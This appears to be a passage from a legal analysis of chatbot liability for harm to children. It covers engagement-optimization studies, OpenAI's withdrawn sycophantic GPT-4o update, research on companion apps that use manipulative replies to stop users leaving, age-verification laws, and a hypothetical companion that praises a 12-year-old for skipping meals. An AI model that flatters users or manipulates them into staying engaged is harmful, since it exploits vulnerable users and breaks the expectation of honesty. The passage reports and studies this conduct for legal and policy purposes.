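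Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026) reports that the states rely on consumer protection laws. Their main theory is deception. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe and reliable when it was harmful, particularly to children. The states cite ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to build dependence. They also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent, and Montana includes a claim under its privacy law. Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which has little to do with holding a child's attention.

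A deception claim avoids several of the Raines' problems. As in New Mexico's case against Meta, a state generally doesn't have to prove injury to a particular child, so it can avoid the rule about suicide. The terms of use also help OpenAI less, because the states are challenging what it told the public. The states say the 12+ and 13+ age ratings helped create a false appearance of safety. In a family's negligence suit, the same ratings would help show that OpenAI expected children.

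But a company could comply with a deception law by making more accurate claims, without making its product less absorbing. OpenAI can also point to changes such as ChatGPT for Teens, a set of stronger safeguards and parental controls that it introduced in August, according to Newsroom America. Those changes do not show whether its earlier statements were true.

The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating OpenAI, though an investigation is not a finding that the company broke the law. The agency's main power in this area comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. Alaap Shah, a lawyer interviewed by the ABA Journal, thinks Section 5 may cover AI tools that mislead or emotionally exploit users.

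Unfairness has more in common with attractive nuisance than deception does. Under the federal statute, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Parts (c) and (d) of section 339 similarly depend on whether children can recognize a danger and whether the risk outweighs the value of leaving it in place. The commission can apply its test without showing that anyone possessed land or trespassed, and the test covers adults as well as children. But the Raines cannot use it to claim damages, because private individuals cannot sue under Section 5.

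## Experiments on how chatbots hold users and what heavy use does

The Raines blame ChatGPT's memory, its flattery and its prompts to keep talking for their son's dependence on it. To persuade a jury, a family in their position needs evidence that such features hold people's attention and that the resulting use can hurt them. Researchers have tested both ideas and found fairly strong evidence for the first and mixed evidence for the second. The participants in the main experiments were adults.

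### How a chatbot comes to hold attention

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which gives it no particular tendency to keep people talking. That tendency can come from a later stage, in which the model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and further training makes highly rated replies more likely. The model's resulting behavior depends heavily on which kinds of replies the system rates highly.

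Some companies have directly optimized their chatbots for engagement. Chai, which makes a companion app, used records of its users' behavior to train a second model that scored possible replies for how engaging they were, and the app discarded the low-scoring ones. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this made the average conversation up to 70 percent longer and increased user retention by more than 30 percent, according to *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023).

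Meta used a more elaborate process for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes models "optimized directly for product engagement metrics". Annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and the team trained the chatbot to produce replies like the top-ranked ones. Another model predicted whether a user would write again within ten minutes, and the team used its predictions to help choose training examples. The team tested each new version for a week on a random group of users. Seven of the eight versions they released increased engagement, and the largest rise in use among people who used the characters was 19.4 percent.

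Papers like these are valuable to a plaintiff because the developers state their purpose and measure their success. But longer conversations are not necessarily compulsive, since people may reasonably talk longer to a chatbot that works better. Over the same series of versions, Meta's models went from following instructions 59.2 percent of the time to 84.8 percent. The team also could not raise engagement at will. One version got very high scores from the reward model, but active users used it 2.9 percent less.

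The replies themselves can hold attention, for example through sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people trusted a sycophantic model more than a neutral one, rated its answers more highly and said they were more likely to use it again. They also became less willing to repair a conflict with another person.

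*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes randomized trials with 3,534 people in which researchers adjusted how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, yet showed growing signs of attachment and a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future. A moderately relationship-seeking model produced the most attachment. Because the researchers controlled this trait, the trials are good evidence that a design choice can cause attachment. They are not evidence of injury, although participants' mental and social health did not improve either.

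Memory lets a chatbot refer to a shared past, which a user would lose by switching to another chatbot. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), an analysis of Reddit posts relevant to teenagers, connects memory and roleplay with attachment and dependence. But people who post about relying too much on a companion are not typical users, and their posts cannot show which feature caused that reliance.

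Follow-up questions give the user a reason to send another message. A system that rewards any reply within ten minutes would presumably favor these questions, even if nobody told the model to ask them. Notifications do not depend on the model's training. The company sends them to bring back users who have left, so it would have trouble calling them accidental.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

Companies can also make a chatbot more absorbing without meaning to. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI later wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

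OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to replies. The ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI believes that this reward and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In some cases ChatGPT's memory made the sycophancy worse, though OpenAI has no evidence that it does so generally.

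The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, even though its guidelines for the model discouraged sycophancy. It trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts and released the update anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Within days of the release, it changed the model's standing instructions and restored an earlier version.

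Nobody at OpenAI seems to have asked for a chatbot that flatters users, whereas Meta's team set out to increase engagement. That difference could matter a lot for punitive damages, which in K.G.M.'s case required malice, oppression or fraud. It matters much less for negligence, because a company can be careless about a side effect it didn't intend. OpenAI chose to reward approval, and researchers who had trained models on user feedback had publicly advised against the practice in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They noted that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do seriously harmful things had happened on some of the only platforms publicly known to train this way.

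The withdrawn update cannot have affected Adam Raine, who died two weeks before it came out. OpenAI's disclosure that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" is more useful to his parents, because he had been talking to earlier versions of the same model. The quick reversal is also evidence that OpenAI could make ChatGPT less agreeable at short notice. American courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a later repair to prove negligence, but they may allow it as proof that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes that.

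### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

Some users tell a chatbot when they are about to leave, which gives it a chance to persuade them to stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found that users said an explicit goodbye in 11 to 23 percent of conversations across three sets of chat records, and in more than half of the longest conversations. They then tested how six popular companion apps responded to goodbyes.

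GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, said goodbye and recorded the reply. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, 1,200 in all. No human user was leaving, although the abstract calls the goodbyes "real farewells". Two of the researchers independently judged whether each reply was manipulative and, if so, which of six tactics it used. They agreed almost every time.

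Across five of the apps, 37.4 percent of the replies to a goodbye were manipulative. The figure was 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 percent for Talkie, 31 percent for Replika, 26.5 percent for Character.AI and 13.5 percent for Chai. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the chatbot would suffer, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. A few ignored the goodbye.

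The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. A plaintiff could cite it to show that a safer design is possible. But Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time, so it does not show what the change would cost a company that depends on keeping people in the app. Chai, which had published a method for maximizing engagement, had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the other five, so training for engagement evidently does not lead directly to manipulation when users say goodbye.

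To test whether these replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built for the experiment. Each participant then sent a goodbye and got either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

After a neutral reply, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages. When Jessie said there was one more thing to say before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four tactics had smaller effects, but all kept people longer than the neutral reply. The most effective tactic added about 80 seconds and three short messages, so the paper's headline figure, that manipulation increased engagement after a goodbye by up to 14 times, is less dramatic than it sounds.

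Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger explained part of the response to the others, but enjoyment did not explain why participants stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued and found that three-quarters of the participants had repeated that they wanted to go. Many were being polite to the chatbot. In a further experiment, the "one more thing" message worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so its effect does not seem to depend on a long relationship.

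This is probably the best evidence a plaintiff has about attraction. The researchers randomly assigned the replies, so the words themselves must have made people stay longer than they had meant to. It is weaker evidence of whether users understand what is happening. When another 1,137 adults read these exchanges, they rated every manipulative reply as more manipulative than the neutral one. But the "one more thing" message, which was the most effective tactic and one of the least resented, did not make them significantly more inclined to give up the app or hold the company liable.

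All participants were adults, with an average age in the forties, and the experiments did not measure lasting harm. De Freitas and colleagues leave it to future research to study adolescents and establish whether these replies come from developers' instructions or emerge from training. Their results therefore don't prove that any company intended its chatbot to manipulate people.

### Whether heavy use causes harm

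In the best-known study of the effects of chatbot use, researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial in which 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). The researchers varied whether people used text, a neutral voice mode or an engaging voice mode, and whether they talked about personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

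The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all of them, whichever condition they were in. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), a companion paper, similarly links signs of dependence to the heaviest users, such as the top tenth.

Only the first of these results comes from the random assignment. Nobody assigned people to use ChatGPT for longer, so the trial can't show whether heavy use made people lonely or lonely people used it more. Cathy Fang herself warned against concluding that more use necessarily does harm, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*. She pointed out that the trial had no comparison group of people who didn't use a chatbot.

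Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, compared using AI with giving it up. They randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked for cheating. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, saw more people in person and felt better supported. They were still less lonely two weeks after the experiment ended.

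The effect on loneliness was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores vary). Participants' mood and general well-being did not change significantly. About a quarter of the one-day group and a seventh of the two-week group dropped out, which makes the comparison less certain. The researchers also accepted only people willing to stop for $40 a week, so they may have missed the most dependent users.

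These results are hard to use as evidence against a particular design. More than 84 percent of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Some of those who gave it up asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with coworkers instead, and Zhao and colleagues think this contact may explain part of the benefit. If so, an assistant with no flattery, persona or memory could make people slightly lonelier just by being useful. How long people usually used ChatGPT each day made no difference to how much they benefited from stopping, though people who had had an account for longer benefited more.

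Studies of companion chatbots are closer to the facts of *Garcia*. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because users had less contact with other people. The study was observational, and only 439 of the original 1,182 participants completed the second survey. The researchers corrected for the dropouts statistically but could not rule out that people kept their companions because they were already becoming isolated.

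A smaller randomized trial had contrary results. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had 183 people either chat with a companion or play word games every day for three weeks. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports no overall effect on the participants' social lives. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, a finding that a defense lawyer would cite to a jury.

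There is also evidence that companions help. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) summarizes experiments in which talking to a companion temporarily reduced loneliness, particularly when people felt heard. It also summarizes experiments in which structured mental health programs reduced anxiety. De Freitas, who led the farewell study, also led one of the loneliness experiments. The review that reports on the word games suggests that companions may be a lifeline for some students in acute distress.

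The findings of benefit and harm may both be right. A lonely person could feel better after each conversation and still see less of other people over a year. A change that protects one teenager might therefore remove something another relies on.

Lawyers distinguish between whether a product can cause a type of harm and whether it harmed a particular plaintiff. The experiments mostly address the first question, and only for mild harms such as loneliness. They provide almost no evidence about suicide. A trial with a thousand participants could easily miss an effect that kills one user in a hundred thousand, so a finding of no average harm doesn't rule out a company's liability. A small rise in loneliness isn't enough to establish liability either. To show what happened to a particular child, a family would have to rely mainly on chat records, medical history and the people who knew the child.

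### What the evidence shows about children

Companies can hardly deny that children use chatbots. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports a nationally representative survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, but 36 percent of nine-year-olds and 55 percent of eleven-year-olds had used one. Among thirteen-year-olds, 73 percent had. Forty-seven percent of teenagers used AI in their free time at least once a week. In every age group, children who had used AI the day before the survey had spent about an hour on it.

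The same survey is much less helpful to plaintiffs on attraction. Only 11 percent of teenage users and 15 percent of users aged 9 to 12 said they enjoyed AI "a lot", and the gap between use and enjoyment was wider for AI than for any other kind of screen media in the survey. Only 4 percent named ChatGPT as the one platform they could not live without, while 32 percent of teenagers and 66 percent of the younger children named YouTube. The Youth AI Safety Institute suggests that many of those surveyed may think of a chatbot as a tool, like a search engine.

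A plaintiff could answer that people can find something hard to stop without enjoying it. The adults in the persona trials grew more attached as their enjoyment declined, and enjoyment did not explain why people stayed with Jessie. The survey average may also hide a minority who use companions intensively. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that young people turn to chatbots when stressed, lonely or anxious, as well as for homework, and that how they use them is linked to their mental health. As with the adults, either could be influencing the other.

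These experiments did not test whether a single sentence that can delay an adult has a stronger effect on a twelve-year-old. Lawyers will want to argue that it does, which is plausible because adolescents are still developing self-control. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), an evidence review, warns that the findings of the MIT and OpenAI trial "do not automatically generalize to adolescents", although it says they support the hypothesis that very humanlike systems could harm adolescents. It describes the evidence on AI and young people's mental health as underdeveloped. A judge may exclude an expert witness whose claims go much further than this evidence.

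The gap is most serious on the question of whether children grasp the risk. Experiments on adults cannot show that a child misjudged a danger because of youth. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* concludes that anyone can be susceptible, so a company could use it against an attractive nuisance claim, just as it could use the suits by adult ChatGPT users.

A direct test would give teenagers and adults the same chatbot and compare how well they recognize its tactics and how easily they stop using it. Researchers would find it hard to justify exposing children to a design they suspect is harmful. Companies may already have some of the answers, because they routinely test new versions on random groups of users. If a company knows or estimates its users' ages, its records could show whether a change held minors longer than adults. A family whose suit survives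 a motion to dismiss can ask for those records.

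## Age checks and companion chatbot laws: what reasonable protection might require

The Stanleys could have protected the boy next door by draining their pool or by putting the fence back. Similarly, a chatbot company can make its chatbot safer for children, or it can use an age gate, which keeps minors out or gives them a restricted version. A fence works without identifying anyone, but an age gate has to distinguish a fifteen-year-old from an adult online, so it usually has to check the adults too.

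### A tort duty to check ages

In 2025, three legal scholars proposed that courts hold a company liable when it fails to take reasonable steps to age gate an app and a minor gets hurt as a result. A company could meet this duty by keeping minors out or by admitting them under suitable rules, such as private default settings or a parent's genuine consent. The scholars had social media, sports gambling and AI in mind. They think that users can too easily lie about their birth dates and that better checks already exist. For example, a trusted intermediary could confirm a user's age to the app without revealing the user's identity.

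They discuss attractive nuisance directly and think it is particularly relevant to an app that officially bans children but has features its maker knows can harm them. They compare social media to a swimming pool, which people enjoy enough to justify some serious risks, and which a sensible gate can make much safer while the pool stays open. They acknowledge that the doctrine has mostly covered physical structures, and that an app that counts as a product may not also count as premises. They respond that courts have applied trespass law to bulk email and to software that used up eBay's server capacity. But those courts were protecting computers as movable property, so a judge could agree with them without accepting that a chatbot is land. The proposal doesn't depend on the analogy to land, since ordinary negligence or product liability could support the same duty.

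The scholars favor age gates partly because they think lawsuits over missing age gates avoid Section 230. The family would be suing over a feature the company left out, not over anything another user posted. The argument is weaker if the company has to check ages only for particular kinds of posts, such as violent ones. Avoiding Section 230 matters less for chatbots, because the company's own model generates the replies.

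They also think the claims can survive a free-speech defense. Admitting or excluding a child expresses very little compared with choosing which posts to promote, and courts routinely apply general tort rules to conduct that involves speech. A company whose terms ban children can hardly say that enforcing the ban would interfere with its message. That last point is good, but it doesn't help against a company that welcomes teenagers.

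An age gate also leaves the product behind it unchanged. Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine were both above the minimum ages for the apps they used, so enforcing those ages better would not have kept them out. They would have needed a safer version for teenagers. The scholars accept that age gates leave many addictive features in place, and see some advantage in letting companies keep experimenting with products for adults. They also think it is useful that determined users can get around a gate, because cutting off someone who is already addicted can do harm. That seems doubtful for children, since a thirteen-year-old who works hard to get back into a companion app may be the one who most needs protection.

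### What *Paxton* allows

A Texas law requires a website to verify that visitors are adults if more than a third of the site's content is sexual material harmful to minors. In June 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law 6 to 3 in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*.

The justices mainly disagreed about how strictly to review the law. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content. Few laws survive this test, which requires the state to use the least restrictive way of serving a compelling interest. The majority instead applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a law that does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. It reasoned that a state can demand proof of age because minors have no right to see material that is obscene for them, and that the burden on adults is incidental. The dissenters would have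 applied strict scrutiny because adults have a right to see this material and now have to identify themselves first.

This reasoning fits a chatbot built for sexual roleplay fairly well, but it fits a homework assistant much less well, because minors have a right to receive most of what the assistant writes. In 2011 the Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, partly because a state cannot create a new category of forbidden speech just for children. A state that banned minors from all companion chatbots would have to explain why its law was more like the Texas law than the California one. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* similarly accepts age checks for erotic chatbots but opposes broad age restrictions.

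### California's first chatbot law

SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026, is meant to make companion chatbots safer without excluding any users. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that can respond in a human-like way, meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over multiple conversations. The definition leaves out bots used only for purposes such as customer service, along with certain video game characters and voice assistants. It does not require a company to market its chatbot as a companion, so Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots.

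Some duties protect users of every age. The operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. It must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content that includes referring at-risk users to crisis services. It must also disclose that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.

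These requirements are modest. At 3.7 hours of use a day, Adam Raine might have seen one reminder on a typical day, and none if he took breaks. OpenAI says ChatGPT had already referred him to help many times. The condition that the operator must know the user's age also gives the operator a reason not to find out.

Anyone who suffers an injury because of a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. Unlike plaintiffs under section 339, they do not have to show that the injury was physical or that they misjudged a danger because of their age.

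### Adam's Law

On September 10, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed 13 child safety bills, including SB 1119. That bill is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, according to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026). It requires an operator either to determine each user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children, so an operator can't avoid providing those protections by not learning users' ages.

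For apps, the operator will mostly rely on a signal from the phone's operating system that puts the user in one of four age brackets. The signal is only as accurate as the age someone entered when setting up the device. For websites, California's attorney general has proposed rules that allow facial analysis, government identification or cryptographic proof of age. Eichen and Leong note that the proposed rules reject self-declared ages and age limits in terms of service.

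The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires four default settings for children, which only a parent can change:

- The chatbot does not use earlier conversations in later ones, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and 17.
- Push notifications are off.
- A single session lasts no more than an hour.
- Total use of the operator's chatbots is no more than two hours a day.

Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, flattering a child excessively, simulating romantic interest, claiming to be human, or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. Several of these rules closely match the experimental evidence. The "one more thing" message that kept adults talking to Jessie would probably count as discouraging a break. Rules about what a chatbot may say are more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than limits on notifications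 or time.

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and repeals SB 243's special duties toward known minors on that date, but most of the replacement duties don't start until July 1. The statute's wording therefore seems to leave California without a specific break reminder rule for minors for six months. The crisis protocol for all users stays in force throughout.

Families can sue under Adam's Law, but less freely than under SB 243. The child must have suffered actual harm, emotional harm must amount to serious distress, and the law lacks SB 243's $1,000 minimum award. Families can sue over failures such as a missing crisis protocol or the wrong default settings, but enforcement of the age check is left to public prosecutors, who can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for negligent violations and $15,000 for intentional ones. So if a company bans children and a weak age check lets one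 in, the family may have no claim under the statute. The tort duty that the three scholars propose would cover such a case.

The law may also help families by requiring an operator to keep relevant records for at least three years when it knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with its chatbot. The operator must also assess the risks to children before releasing a new chatbot, and a company that has written down a risk will find it hard to argue that the risk was unforeseeable.

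### New York, Colorado and Congress

New York's companion chatbot law, S-3008C, came before California's SB 243. It requires companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. The state's attorney general enforces the law, and families cannot sue under it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes California's law as the first with protections tailored to minors. Public Knowledge reports that a separate New York bill, S 5668, would go much further by making companies strictly liable if they ignore the required safety measures and a minor then harms themselves.

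Colorado's 2026 law requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, whether or not it can act as a companion. According to Eichen and Leong, the draft regulations suggest that largely the same techniques will meet both Colorado's and California's requirements.

The bill in Congress closest to attractive nuisance is the Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which would let people harmed by AI systems sue in federal court. A developer would not have to warn users about open and obvious risks, but the court would presume that no risk is open and obvious to a user under 18. Section 339(c) of the Restatement requires the child to prove that, because of their youth, they did not understand the danger, and Dolores Garcia lost on that point. The bill uses a similar idea but puts the burden on the company, even when the user is 17. The presumption applies only to claims about warnings,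 though, and the user would still have to prove that the missing warning caused the harm. The bill also covers emotional distress, which section 339 does not.

The bill is unlikely to pass soon. In June 2026, BillTrack50 still listed its September 2025 referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee as the latest action. Mollenkamp (2026) reports in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that the bill's sponsor, Senator Richard Durbin, retires in January. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends, someone will have to reintroduce it. Its Republican cosponsor, Josh Hawley, could do so.

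Senator Hawley's GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30, 2026, according to his office's *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). Another Senate committee has advanced four child safety proposals, some of which cover chatbots. They compete with a House package that several senators consider "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

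### Breaking or obeying a safety statute

Violating a safety statute can help establish negligence in an ordinary lawsuit. In many states, an unexcused violation is negligence in itself (negligence per se) if the statute was meant to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm that occurred. Other states treat the violation only as evidence of negligence. In California, it creates a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut by showing that it did what a careful person trying to obey the law would have done.

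Suppose in late 2027 a chatbot company asks only for a birth date, and a twelve-year-old lies, gets the adult version and comes to harm. The child is among the people Adam's Law protects, and the harm may well be the kind it is meant to prevent. The family could therefore argue for the presumption, even though the statute does not itself let them sue over the age check. Both California laws preserve duties under other law, which supports this argument, but no court has ruled on it yet.

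The presumption would settle only whether the company was careless. A family suing over a missing break reminder would still have to show that the reminder would have made a difference. The new laws also don't apply to earlier conduct. SB 243 took effect after both Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine had died, so their families cannot claim that anyone violated it.

Obeying a statute is usually good evidence of reasonable care but not a complete defense. Judges have treated industry practice the same way since the Nebraska turntable case. A company that enforced the two-hour limit could still be negligent if it knew a particular child was in danger and did nothing. Legislatures can give companies more protection, as Michigan does for products that meet federal standards.

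The AI LEAD Act would favor plaintiffs more than California's rule does. A product that broke a safety rule would automatically count as defective with respect to the risks that rule addressed, while compliance would only be something a court could consider. Bexis (2025) calls this biased. Some imbalance is reasonable, because a statute normally sets a minimum and its drafters cannot anticipate every danger. But the imbalance works better for clear rules than vague ones. A court can easily establish whether notifications were off, but two juries could well disagree about whether a chatbot's praise was excessive.

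### What companies have tried

After Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, the company gave users under 18 a separate, more restrictive model and added monitoring tools for parents. From November 25, 2025, it barred minors from open-ended conversations but still let them make stories and videos. Public Knowledge preferred the earlier approach because it kept the technology available to young people.

OpenAI's age-prediction software estimates whether a ChatGPT user is probably under 18, based on account details and patterns of use such as the time of day. Likely minors get a restricted version, and adults misclassified as minors can verify their age.

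Any such system will miss some minors and restrict some adults. Suppose that 100 out of every 1,000 users are minors, and that the software recognizes 90 percent of them but also flags 10 percent of the adults. It would restrict 90 minors and 90 adults and miss 10 minors. At those rates, a service with 100 million users would treat a million minors as adults. The company could identify more minors by restricting anyone it was unsure about, but more adults would then have to prove their age.

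A court would want to know the actual error rates of a company's age checks, including for children who are trying to look older. Researchers have found many underage users in Horizon Worlds and on popular chatbots, which suggests that weaker checks often fail. Negligence law does not require a perfect check, but a company that knows its check often fails would struggle to argue that it is reasonable.

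### Objections to age gates

Privacy is probably the most serious objection to age checks. Under the GUARD Act, everyone would have to verify their age before using an AI companion, and again later. The Record reports that users might have to provide identification, biometric data or financial information. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend, so a leak that linked their chats to a passport or a face could do real damage. California's operating system signal is less intrusive because it passes on only an age bracket. Age prediction also spares most people from showing documents, but it requires the company to analyze their behavior.

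Adults also lose some access to speech. Under Adam's Law, a company can avoid checking ages by treating everyone as a child, but it cannot lift the default limits on time and memory until it actually knows that a user is an adult. An adult who does not want to prove their age may therefore be limited to two hours a day. This is a much smaller burden than losing access altogether, but it falls on people the law is not trying to protect.

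Public Knowledge worries about small developers, particularly those who release open-source models that anyone can modify. The AI LEAD Act generally requires the claimant to prove that a better design was available, limits strict liability to foreseeable uses and misuses, and excludes harm caused solely by someone else's substantial modification. Its text therefore does not support Public Knowledge's claims that developers would have to prove that they had adopted a reasonable alternative design or that none existed, and that they could be strictly liable even for unforeseeable uses. Still, a small team might not be able to afford to defend even a suit it would win. Adam's Law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its audits until 2032, but not from its other duties.

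State legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills by August 2026, and Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that companies could also face rules that conflict from state to state. Ambrose prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms.

Bans could also cut isolated teenagers off from something that helps them, since there is evidence that companion chatbots can relieve loneliness, at least for a while. Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, AB 1064, in 2025 because he thought it might stop young people from using AI at all. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. It is hard to guarantee that a language model will never do that, so the bill could have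 worked as a ban.

Time limits and a safer design avoid most of that burden, but they depend on parents. Even a responsible teenager cannot change the default settings if their parents will not link an account. Telling parents about a crisis could also be dangerous in an abusive home. Under Adam's Law, the company does not have to notify a parent if that risks serious harm to the child, and it can offer a direct connection to a crisis line instead. But the company would have to judge the risk from the child's messages, and it may know very little about the parents.

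## The five-part test applied to a chatbot

No complaint, court opinion or article from 2025 or 2026 seems to have argued that a chatbot is an attractive nuisance. Such an argument may exist, because families have filed dozens of suits and the phrase could easily appear in a negligence count, as it did in the Rodriguez complaint against Meta and Snap. The closest source is the 2025 proposal for a tort duty to check ages, which discusses the doctrine.

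Lawyers who know about the doctrine have chosen other claims. Matthew Bergman, who helped write the Rodriguez complaint, also signed the original complaint in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2024). Its eleven counts include strict liability, negligence and unjust enrichment, but not attractive nuisance. Bergman did use one idea from land law, arguing that Character Technologies took on the duty a business owes an invitee when it charged people to use its app. *A.F. v. Character Technologies* (2024), a Texas suit on behalf of two more young users, includes claims under strict liability, negligence and a state consumer protection law. According to McGuireWoods, Zane Shamblin's parents relied on product liability theories. Tech Justice Law describes its October 2026 suits against OpenAI as negligence claims.

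Scholars have mostly taken the same approach. BFHU's *Addictive by Design* (2026) summarizes an article in which the legal scholar Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero proposes applying product liability to AI companions. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) notes that it is still unclear exactly which part of tort law governs them.

These choices make sense, because the companies willingly gave accounts to most of the young users in these cases. Attractive nuisance has its best chance where the company never gave the child permission. A hypothetical case can show how well the doctrine would work there.

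### Nora and the adults-only companion

Suppose Nora, a 12-year-old in Ohio, signs up for a companion chatbot whose terms allow only adults. The app asks only for a birth date, and she enters a false one. Ohio has adopted section 339 and still classifies visitors by whether they had permission.

For five months, she talks to one character for about three hours a day. It remembers her worries, tells her she is special and objects when she says goodnight. When she starts skipping meals, it praises her self-control. She collapses at school and spends three weeks in the hospital with heart damage. The company's staff had estimated that 2 million of its users were minors.

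A service like this is not far-fetched, since Character.AI's open-ended chats have been adults-only since late 2025.

### Land, possession, trespass and physical harm

Nora's lawyers would have to start with the land requirement, and their best argument is that courts already stretch old categories to cover software. Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads* explains how the federal judge in the social media litigation did this with the category of products. The Restatement defines a product mainly as a tangible thing, but it also covers intangible things, such as electricity, when people distribute and use them in ways similar enough to tangible ones.

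The lawyers could add an argument from Ohio law. In 1932 the Supreme Court of Ohio ruled on the case of a six-year-old who touched a high-voltage transformer in a vacant lot where children often played. It held the power company to a negligence standard even though the child was trespassing, and later judges called this the "dangerous instrumentality" rule. When the court adopted section 339 in the pool case, it merged the two rules and said the same test should apply to "an apparatus or a condition of property". A chatbot is more like a transformer than a hole in the ground, because the company is actively running it.

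The company's much better argument is that a chatbot is not on land, whereas the transformer and everything else in these cases were. The Restatement's definition of a product expressly allows comparisons with intangible things, but section 339 is limited to conditions "upon land" and has no similar clause. Nora would probably lose on this requirement if she brought attractive nuisance as a separate claim. The remaining requirements matter if a judge is willing to drop the land requirement, much as New Mexico's judges dropped the possession requirement in the airplane case, or to use section 339 as a guide to what ordinary negligence requires.

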